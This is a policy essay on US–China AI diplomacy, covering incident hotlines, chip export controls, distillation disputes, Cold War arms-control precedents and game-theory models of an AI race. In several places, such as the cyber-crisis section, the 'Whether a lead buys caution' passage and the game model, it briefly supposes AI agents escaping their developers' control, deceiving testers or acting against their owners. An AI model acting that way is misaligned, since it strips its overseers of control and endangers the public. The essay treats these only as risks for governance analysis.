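In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings to agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model these meetings on the two militaries' talks on maritime safety, which they see as evidence that the countries can sustain a narrow dialogue when both find it useful. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. But the maritime talks were among those China cancelled in 2022, and they did not resume until 2024. Regular meetings may help officials understand a warning, but they can't guarantee that anyone will be allowed to answer it.

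The trade officials who negotiated the AI channel may have an advantage as its hosts, since they have kept meeting through repeated disputes over tariffs and chips. A channel they hosted might stay open in a crisis that shut down other channels, but they would need engineers with them to understand the warnings.

### A line for cyber crises

If AI reliably obeyed its owners, nobody could excuse an incident by saying that the AI acted on its own. If an AI system broke into a Chinese company, someone would have intended it. That person could be a criminal, a spy, someone who had stolen the model or an employee with a grudge, and the government of the country they worked from might still be innocent. Elmgren and Koh's list of shared risks includes misuse by non-state actors, theft, malfunctions, loss of control and unintended effects across borders. Obedient AI would remove only loss of control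 and some of the malfunctions.

With obedient AI, the typical message would change from "our system did this and we did not mean it" to "somebody else did this". The new message could be harder to prove, because a company whose agents escape at least has records of the escape, whereas a government that blames a criminal with a downloaded open-weight model may have none. That government could convince the victim only by finding the criminal. Elmgren and Koh keep questions of blame out of their channel, but in this case the two governments would want to discuss almost nothing except blame.

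Obedient AI would arguably make such crises easier to manage. As long as agents sometimes escape, a government can disguise a deliberate attack as an accident, and an honest government can't easily prove that its accident was real. If everyone knew that AI did only what its owners intended, that disguise would fail, and states might be more careful about what they ordered. Obedience alone would not be enough, because a government could still claim that its systems occasionally misbehaved, and outsiders who had never inspected them could not contradict it.

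In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a similar hotline, for problems that arose when one country asked the other for help with cybercrime, but the talks it belonged to faded during Trump's first term. Both governments still want to stop criminals, so the channel would remain useful for that. They have much less to say to each other about attacks they order themselves. Elmgren and Koh would handle attacks clearly attributed to a state through other channels. Bessent acknowledged the limits of the new dialogue in November when he said that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

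A government might sometimes want to use the channel even when its software has done what it was written to do. In 2017 Russian military hackers released malicious software against Ukraine, and it worked as written but also spread to shipping companies, drug makers and hospitals around the world. If an American cyberattack on a Chinese military network spread to hospitals in the same way, a quick warning could save lives, but Washington would have to admit to the attack to send it.

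## Disputes over chips and distillation

The United States and China have not agreed on who may use the best AI chips, or on whether a company may train its model on the outputs of a rival's model. Each government has acted alone on these questions, sometimes within days of calling for cooperation on AI. In these disputes, each country mostly fears that the other's AI will work as its owner intends. The disputes therefore give some idea of how the two countries would get along if loss of control were no longer a danger.

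### What China may buy or rent

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says American controls have grown "in fits and starts" since 2022.

| Date | American step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad chip controls | Ended sales of the most advanced Nvidia chips to China |
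| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule | Would have required licences worldwide for chips and some model weights; neither administration enforced it |
| 15 January 2026 | New licensing policy | Let companies apply, case by case, to sell the H200 chip to China |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on ownership | Confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever they are |
| 16 November 2026 | Remote access rule | Restricted the renting of chips in overseas data centres |

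The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made the January change in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, a seller may send China and Macau at most half as many of these chips as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that nobody on an American blacklist can use the chips remotely. In May, the bureau confirmed that a Chinese company could not avoid the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary abroad (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

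Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. According to AsiaOne, he saw "a paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

The November rule closes a gap in the earlier ones, which stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips but not from renting time on them in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese-owned companies a significant amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 H200s provide. Data centres already above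 it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts software that recommends products or videos. It also requires a licence for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

The bureau says such computing power could support uses such as more effective weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. An obedient system could serve all of these purposes, probably better than one with aims of its own.

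The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its remote access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and the rule took effect on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury secretary leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so his department helped write the newest limit on Chinese AI. American officials say they keep the two subjects apart, but Chinese officials deal with the Treasury secretary on both.

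Diplomacy may have delayed US action on chip diversion at least once. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department drew criticism for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the delay was due to the general state of relations, and Trump's remark did not connect it with AI safety.

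### Copying a model through its answers

A developer distils a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Companies routinely do this to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

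On 8 September, twelve days before the AI talks in New York, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They said the companies bought access through grey-market intermediaries that hid the users' identities and locations. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model whose hacking skills British and American testers later measured.

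The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the scale, the deception and the breach of the American companies' terms. They also call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, which is harder to establish. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) cites two people familiar with Chinese developers who consider distillation one factor among several in the developers' progress.

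China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It accused Washington of a double standard and of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and promised countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models too. These statements address the complaint about the technique, but not the one about fake accounts.

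American officials and companies have mostly complained of lost advantage and safeguards. Anthropic warns of misuse, because a model distilled illicitly is unlikely to keep the protections that stop users from building biological weapons or launching cyberattacks. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned instead that distillation can strip out guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports.

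The agencies seem to have given little weight to loss of control when they recommended that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. The purpose is to make a Chinese model trained on those responses less capable, but the alterations might also make it less predictable. Officials who mainly feared that a Chinese system would escape its developers would presumably hesitate to recommend tampering with its training data.

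### China's draft controls

On 16 October China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. The draft would exempt technology already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

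The draft appeared five weeks after the ministry threatened countermeasures, though the timing alone does not show a connection. A licence requirement could help with loss of control if officials used it to ask how a model behaves before allowing its export. But the draft treats open source leniently, which favours the form of release that leaves developers with the least control over their models. The draft could also make safety cooperation harder if Chinese engineers needed permission to compare unpublished testing methods with Americans.

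### Whether a lead buys caution

Some supporters of American restrictions connect them with keeping AI under human control. The student article *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) starts from the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents involving Anthropic's and Meta's models. Hansen wants Congress to outlaw the theft of AI models and the government to blacklist Chinese laboratories that distil them, so that the United States has more time to develop its own models safely.

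The argument that a lead gives a company time for caution is sound, though incomplete. A company whose nearest rival is a year behind can spend three months studying a model that deceived its testers and still release it first. If the rival is one month behind, the company loses its lead by waiting that long. Distillation shortens the gap and makes caution less profitable. An article in Just Security points out that laboratories which extract an American model's abilities avoid the safety, computing and engineering costs of producing them. An American developer that pays for months of testing may then have to compete with a cheap copy from a company that did not.

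But a lead gives time for caution only if the leader uses it that way. Neither the November rule nor the September advisory calls for American companies to slow down. Chen and Li report that Bessent said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". An official who believes that has a strong reason to use a lead to get further ahead.

American restrictions can also make Chinese AI harder to monitor. Asia Times says that tighter chip controls pushed Chinese developers towards distillation, which needs less computing power. If that is right, the controls encouraged a practice that Washington now wants to restrict. The remote access rule could also reduce oversight if it pushes Chinese companies from rented chips abroad to chips at home. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the operator can identify it and cut it off, perhaps at Washington's request. Washington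 has no such option with a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese chips. If the resulting models are open-weight, the developer loses control of them too. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* treats the popularity of these models as a sign that safeguards that depend on developers have limits.

Slower Chinese progress would still reduce one danger directly, because a laboratory without enough chips to train a highly capable model cannot lose control of one. Whether export controls reduce the overall risk depends largely on whether they hold China back for long, and the evidence is mixed. Chinese models have trailed American ones by months rather than years through four years of restrictions.

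The disputes also damage trust. Chinese experts cited by Chen and Li warn that if countries restrict ordinary exchanges of models and contact between research institutions, safety testing will suffer too. They point to a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, which led some in the British government to fear that companies were going along with American protectionism. Britain is an American ally, so an exchange of testing methods with China would be more vulnerable to the same pressure.

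Many Chinese commentators object to discussing safety on these terms. Before the September talks, Asia Times quoted the columnist Chen Xia, who predicted "toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on China's priorities, including access to technology. A Global Times commentary quoted in the same article argued that Washington no longer expects to eliminate China as a competitor and is trying to keep its lead for as long as possible. To someone who believes this, making safety promises would mean China agreeing to slow itself down when the chip rules already hold it back.

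Beijing has not acted as if it fully accepts this objection. It sent a vice premier to New York days after the distillation advisory. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, with the remote access rule already public, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI. However, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs could test the détente.

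### Chips for safety

The two countries could try to settle the chip dispute with a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. For example, Beijing might require every developer of a large model to test it for deception and self-replication, and Washington might license chips better than the H200 to developers that complied.

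Such a deal would address the grievance that dominated the Geneva talks. It would also give Beijing a reason to regulate its companies regardless of how much its leaders fear runaway AI. Washington could release the chips in batches and stop if China violated the terms, and the H200 policy shows that it can attach conditions to sales.

Paying a country to avoid a disaster that would hurt it too could make sense, because each country bears the full burden of its own caution while others get part of the benefit. Without a payment, even a government that was sincerely afraid might do too little.

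Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, opposes any such deal and calls a grand bargain leading to a broad détente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". He does not argue the point at length, but there are good reasons for his view. Once Washington had delivered the chips, it could not take them back if Beijing quietly stopped enforcing a safety rule. More chips would also let Chinese companies build more dangerous models sooner, perhaps before the promised tests worked well. And if Beijing learned that it could trade safety measures for concessions, it would have a motive to withhold those measures until it was offered something in return. Singer's own proposal, to compare testing methods, does not require such a trade.

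Another difficulty is that if Chinese companies order few H200s even when they are allowed to, permission to buy more is worth little, and Washington would have to offer the more advanced chips it least wants to sell. Xi reportedly asked for looser controls in September, so Beijing still values those chips, but it will value them less as China's own chips improve.

The two governments have exchanged concessions on export controls before. In late 2025 the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. In exchange, China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Each side's controls could hurt the other, and each side could easily check whether the other was keeping its promise,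 for example by seeing whether the metals arrived. A Chinese promise to test AI models carefully would lack both advantages. The United States could not readily check it, and China would be limiting its own freedom rather than giving up a way to hurt the United States.

### Rivalry over AI that works

Nearly every reason the two governments have given for these measures would remain even if AI always obeyed its owners. Washington would still want to keep its best chips from Chinese hackers and weapons designers, and Beijing would still resent being denied them. On this evidence, relations would consist largely of restrictions and retaliation, with short truces when each side had something the other needed. The two governments could still hold talks on other subjects, as the Shenzhen meeting showed.

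The evidence is imperfect, partly because fear of losing control is already part of the disputes. If American models were reliably obedient, Hansen's case for restrictions would be much weaker, and the restrictions might lose some political support. But governments that trusted their own systems would also have one less reason not to race, and might tighten their restrictions further. The present disputes cannot show which effect would be larger.

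Part of the anger over distillation is commercial and has nothing to do with China, since an American company would also object if another American company used thousands of fake accounts to copy its model. Chips are an especially hard subject because computing power that helps one country's developers also helps them compete against the other's. Still, the two countries reached an agreement on nuclear command, which a forecast based on chips alone would have missed.

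The United States has better chips and China wants them, so Washington has little to gain from mutual limits and Beijing has little to offer. If the two countries had equally good chips and equally controllable AI, each could accept limits in exchange for limits on the other.

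## What US–Soviet arms control shows about weapons that obey

The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted limits on their nuclear weapons in exchange for limits on the other's. These weapons had no aims of their own and did what their owners ordered. A missile stayed in its silo until a crew launched it, then flew where the crew had aimed it. Both governments worried about an accidental launch, but they worried more about a deliberate one. The Cold War is therefore the closest historical case to a rivalry over controllable AI.

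### Four agreements

The table covers the main agreements from the first decade of US–Soviet arms control. ABM stands for "anti-ballistic missile", and SALT for "Strategic Arms Limitation Talks".

| Agreement | What the two governments feared | What they promised | How each could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Accident, miscalculation or surprise attack | To keep a direct line working and deliver messages promptly to their leaders | No formal check, but each would notice if the other did not answer |
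| Accidents agreement, September 1971 | A detonation nobody had ordered, or a false alarm | To guard against accidents and report them at once | Consultations, but no inspections |
| Incidents at sea, May 1972 | Collisions and mock attacks that could start a fight | To keep their distance, signal and stop simulated attacks | Crews could see for themselves; annual reviews |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I Interim Agreement, May 1972 | An endless race in missiles and missile defences | To limit interceptors and freeze missile numbers | Satellites and a joint commission |

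The hotline is the simplest of these. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each government ran the line on its own territory, and Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. The American paper that proposed the line argued against listing every situation in which leaders might use it, according to FAS's history, *Hot Line Agreements*. The AI incident channel of 2026 is similarly vague, but that does not mean it will fail.

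The accidents agreement comes closest to AI safety. In the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, as reproduced by the U.S. Department of State, each side promised to guard against "accidental or unauthorized use" of its nuclear weapons. If an unexplained incident might involve a detonation, the side that owned the weapon would immediately notify the other and try to disarm or destroy the weapon. Both also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their warning systems, and to announce missile launches that would cross their own borders in the other's direction. But each side decided for itself how far to improve its safeguards, promising to do so only "as it deems necessary".

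The naval agreement dealt with dangerous behaviour that was often deliberate, such as ships bumping each other. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes a Soviet bomber that made several close passes of an American aircraft carrier in May 1968, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Naval staffs settled the rules in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this to practical discussion away from political attention. The two sides agreed to share information about incidents through naval attachés and to meet every year, as FAS explains. Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. Relations were also improving at the time, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop. But in 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during an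 Arab–Israeli war, there were no serious incidents between them.

The missile agreements went further because they limited the weapons themselves. The ABM Treaty let each country defend two areas, with at most 100 interceptors in each (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Interim Agreement froze the numbers of long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles for five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each side would check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that researchers had worked intensively on ways to verify an agreement without entering the other country.

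### Which fears resemble loss of control

Of the fears behind these agreements, only the fear of accidental or unauthorised use resembles the fear of losing control over AI. A bomb that goes off without orders is briefly outside its owner's control. But a faulty warhead doesn't copy itself, hide or resist, which is why the two governments could sensibly promise to disarm one. "Unauthorised" use also includes a launch by an officer who disobeys orders. In that case the missile works as designed but the wrong person controls it, much as a rogue employee might misuse a controllable AI.

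Misreading the other side is a different problem from losing control of a weapon. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the hotline so that Moscow would know what orders the American fleet was following and not misunderstand its movements. Leaders could also use the line to complain about the other side's deliberate actions. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* records that Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the US election.

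The ABM Treaty limited missile interceptors, which addressed both the cost of an endless arms race and the danger of deliberate attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and expects 100 to survive a surprise attack. If its rival builds 200 interceptors, the rival might hope to strike first and stop whatever comes back. The country would then build more missiles so that enough could get through, and the rival would build more interceptors. If both sides have few interceptors, retaliation gets through, so striking first gains nothing and there is less reason to keep building. This reasoning assumes that every missile and interceptor does exactly what its owner wants.

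Rivals can cooperate over weapons even when they don't fear losing control of them. But the record also gives some support to people who want US–China talks to begin with loss of control, because the United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to deal with accidental war, which neither wanted, than with the size of their arsenals. According to the Department of State's account, the negotiators found early on that both sides were concerned about accidental war, and they signed the accidents agreement eight months before the missile agreements.

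### Talking is easier than limiting

The US–Soviet agreements on the hotline, accidents and incidents at sea removed no weapons from either country. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, puts the new US–China dialogue and incident channel in the same class of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests going a little further with an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the naval one, for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. Some Chinese experts also like the precedent. Zhou, in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, recommends verifiable measures of this kind for AI, cyber operations and space.

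Measures like these mostly require that neither side wants to fight by mistake, and neither side would want that even if AI were controllable. Limits on the weapons themselves required more favourable conditions, and it is much less clear that AI meets them.

### A crisis that frightened both sides

Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, and that the crisis gave both sides a "visceral sense of responsibility" for preventing catastrophe. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy in Biden's National Security Council, thinks China's leaders lack comparable experience.

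The Cuban missile crisis clearly mattered, but the idea of the hotline was older. According to FAS's history, both governments had proposed better communication between leaders by July 1962, but the Soviet Union had made this part of a much larger disarmament programme and would not separate the two. After the crisis, the United States argued that the two countries could adopt such measures one at a time, and the Soviet Union accepted at least this one. The crisis explains the agreements of 1971 and 1972 less fully, as they came roughly a decade later.

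The Cuban missile crisis was mainly about weapons that their owners controlled. Nikita Khrushchev sent the missiles to Cuba deliberately, although some of his officers shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval. Controllable AI could lead to a similar crisis, for instance if an AI-directed cyberattack brought the United States and China close to war. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 alarmed many people but did not bring the two countries that close. They might not survive such a crisis, and McGuire rejects the idea of waiting for one because it would have to be terrible enough to change Beijing's priorities.

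### Parity and its critics

Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat writing for the Stimson Center, points out that Washington and Moscow reached their agreements while relations were improving and their strategic arsenals were roughly equal. She found neither condition in US–China relations when she wrote. But the American and Chinese presidents have met repeatedly in 2026, and Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, so the comparison is less discouraging for AI than for nuclear weapons.

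Parity mattered for the missile limits but not for the hotline. In 1963 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but both wanted a way to talk. This suggests that the AI incident channel can work while one country is ahead, but that limits on AI may have to wait until the two are closer to parity.

China Books Review's *Before parity* similarly argues from nuclear history that a credible conversation about governing AI won't be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. McGuire thinks almost the opposite. He wants Washington to tighten export controls until its lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, because he thinks Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it.

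Early Cold War history fits *Before parity* better. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. A country that is far behind has reason to see such a proposal as a trap, as Chinese officials reportedly did in 2024. McGuire could reply that the Soviet Union expected to catch up, and that his policy aims to keep China from expecting the same. But for that, the controls would have to work far better than they have so far.

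According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists believe that the Soviet Union's arms control concessions weakened it and contributed to its decline. They would need a reason to think that China would fare better under a similar agreement.

### Whether anyone can win

By 1972 both countries had missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker's cities, so each expected to lose a nuclear war, whoever started it. Their 1988 agreement on missile launches, reproduced by Russian Life (2009), states that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The ABM Treaty helped keep nuclear war unwinnable because each government promised not to defend its whole territory against its main enemy, which made sense only if it had stopped hoping to win.

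Many people in Washington and Beijing hope to win at AI. Lonergan quotes Trump saying "whoever wins AI wins". If controllable AI let one country find the other's submarines, or disable the other's command network before it could respond, the leading country would have little reason to accept limits and the other would have strong reason to cheat. But nuclear weapons may prevent any such victory. As long as China can destroy San Francisco, the United States has not defeated it, however good American software becomes. Nobody knows which of these views is right, and whether the Cold War precedent for limits carries over to controllable AI depends heavily on the answer.

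Like the nuclear weapons of 1972, uncontrollable AI gives countries a reason for restraint, because nobody can expect to win with a system that acts against its owner. If engineers learn to control AI, that reason disappears, and the United States and China are left with whatever restraint their nuclear weapons provide.

Cost is a weaker reason for restraint in AI than it was in the Cold War arms race. Thornton notes that both superpowers wanted to reduce their rapidly rising military spending. AI models, unlike missiles, can earn money for their owners, and private investors pay for much of the race. Neither Washington nor Beijing would save much by ending it, and both would worry about losing an industry.

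### Counting silos and counting chips

Satellites could photograph and count missile silos, which stayed in place from year to year, but they cannot count software. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give the example of a model that writes a legal brief in the morning and drafts a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote this part of their article. They conclude that inspections and numerical limits cannot work for AI, and that the United States should instead deny its rivals the technology.

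Supporters of verification would check compliance by counting hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the researcher Baker's argument that verifying AI might be no harder than successful nuclear verification has been, provided governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Large data centres should be easy enough to find, and according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but expect that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them.

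Washington and Moscow eventually accepted inspections too, including hundreds in the first few years of START I. They signed that treaty in 1991, almost two decades after SALT I and near the end of the Soviet Union. For AI, inspections might have to come first, because a satellite can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are doing.

### Weapons that belong to companies

Governments owned all the weapons these agreements covered, but companies own the leading American AI models. A promise between governments would therefore restrain a controllable American model only if the US government could restrain the company that owns it.

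Pedrozo raises a similar objection to a US–China version of the naval agreement. It would bind the two navies, but he found that Chinese law-enforcement ships and civilian vessels, including fishing trawlers, carried out most of the harassment of American ships. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if a government kept its own promise while a nominally private company did the forbidden work.

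Dodge and Hochberg treat private ownership as a reason for pessimism. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and they infer that one company can now produce more offensive cyber capability than a state. But they also report that in June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, from public release. A government that can do this with a letter could probably make its companies comply with a treaty if it wanted to. Beijing has at least as much power over Chinese companies. Compliance would be harder to ensure for open-weight models, or where governments prefer not to check what their companies are doing.

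### Warheads after SALT I

The arms race continued despite the missile agreements. SALT I froze the number of missiles but not the number of warheads each could carry, so both countries put several warheads on one missile. By the late 1980s each had more than 10,000 strategic warheads, far more than in 1972. In the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared for the Moscow summit, Henry Kissinger's office predicted that opponents would say "nothing has been done to reduce the offensive threats" the United States would face.

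Defenders of the agreements can say that the arsenals might have grown even faster without them, and that the talks prepared the way for real cuts later, but neither claim is easy to test. The growth in warheads suggests a problem for any agreement that limits AI chips. Developers could respond with algorithms that get more out of each chip, just as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile.

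The ABM Treaty lasted for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. By then the Soviet Union was gone and Russia was much weaker. The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which was short compared with the years needed to build a national missile defence. In AI, six months is almost as long as the average gap between American and Chinese models. A country that gave notice and then sped up its development might be too far ahead to catch by the time the other could respond.

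### The secret biological weapons programme

The worst Soviet breach concerned biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a month before the missile agreements, and then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the convention has no formal verification and has been "notoriously violated". In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

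Dodge and Hochberg use the Soviet Union's poor compliance record to argue against any treaty on AI. They think American courts and institutions would make the United States obey, while Chinese leaders would ignore their obligations and use the delay to catch up. The biological programme fits this argument well, and the missile agreements less so, though the Soviet Union cheated on them too. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards, but in 1983 American satellites spotted one under construction deep inside Siberia. Moscow admitted the violation six years later and dismantled the radar. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists other alleged breaches, including silos that housed launch control centres. Critics could argue about those silos because American intelligence had seen them.

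The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak also weakens the idea that a shared fear of losing control would be enough to make governments cooperate. The leak harmed the Soviet Union's own people and gave its government good reason to fear its germ weapons, yet the government kept the programme and lied about the accident. A government that lost control of a secret AI system might do the same.

With controllable AI, limits on training may be easier to check than limits on use. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, which satellites can find, so a limit on training could resemble the missile agreements. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, and the same machines can do harmless or harmful work. A promise not to use a model to plan attacks on power grids would therefore be about as hard to check as a promise about what a vaccine factory makes.

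## Would cooperation last if AI reliably obeyed its owners?

No AI system yet obeys its owners reliably enough to remove the fear of losing control, so nobody can observe how rival governments would behave without that fear. Game theory is a rough substitute for observation. It can show what else would have to be true for the US and China to keep cooperating, though it can't predict what they would do.

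### A game with invented numbers

In this game, the United States and China each decide, once and at the same time, whether to restrain themselves or race for the most powerful AI. The payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If both restrain themselves, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 3, because both spend heavily and neither stays ahead. But if either races, an AI system escapes control with probability p, and both then get −30 instead.

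A state that races alone gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −30 with probability p, so on average it gets 10 − 40p. Average payoffs in the other cases are calculated the same way.

| A state's choice | Its rival's choice | Average payoff | If p = 0 | If p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Race | Restrain | 10 − 40p | 10 | 2 |
| Restrain | Race | −30p | 0 | −6 |
| Race | Race | 3 − 33p | 3 | −3.6 |

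If AI always obeys, p is 0 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival restrains itself (10 instead of 6) or races (3 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both restrained themselves.

If AI might escape, a state gains by racing against a restrained rival only if 10 − 40p is more than 6, which requires p to be below 0.10. At p = 0.2, a state that expects its rival to show restraint gets 6 from restraint and 2 from racing. But a state that expects its rival to race still prefers to race, because −3.6 is better than −6. The rival's racing already endangers everyone, and holding back would add the risk of defeat. This is an assurance game, in which fear of escape makes restraint stable only if each state trusts the other to hold back.

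At p = 0.2, a state should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that its rival will too. At p = 0.12, it needs to be about 77 percent sure. So making AI safer, but not completely safe, would make an agreement to hold back harder to keep, and each government would want better proof that the other was complying.

Safer AI could still benefit both states. When p is 0.2, each state gets 6 if they trust each other and −3.6 if they don't. When p is 0, each gets 3. On these numbers, obedient AI leaves them worse off only if they would otherwise have restrained themselves.

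The threshold of 0.10 follows from a general rule in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher. The rule compares how bad a catastrophe would be with how good winning would be, both measured against the outcome in which nobody races. In the game above, winning alone adds 4 and a catastrophe takes away 36, nine times as much, so the threshold is a risk of one in ten. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning was good, the threshold would be one in a hundred, and if the two were equal, it would be one in two. One reader objected that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning far more than the essay assumes.

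### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI turns out well. Enmity between the teams also ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if another team succeeds, to 1, where it minds as much as it would mind a disaster.

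Suppose two teams have full enmity, neither knows its own or the other's skill, and skill can be anything from 0 to 1. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. If enmity falls by half, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. But if the teams have full enmity and know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises to two in three, because a leader with a close rival chooses less safety. This complicates diplomacy, because inspections are meant to show each side what the other is doing.

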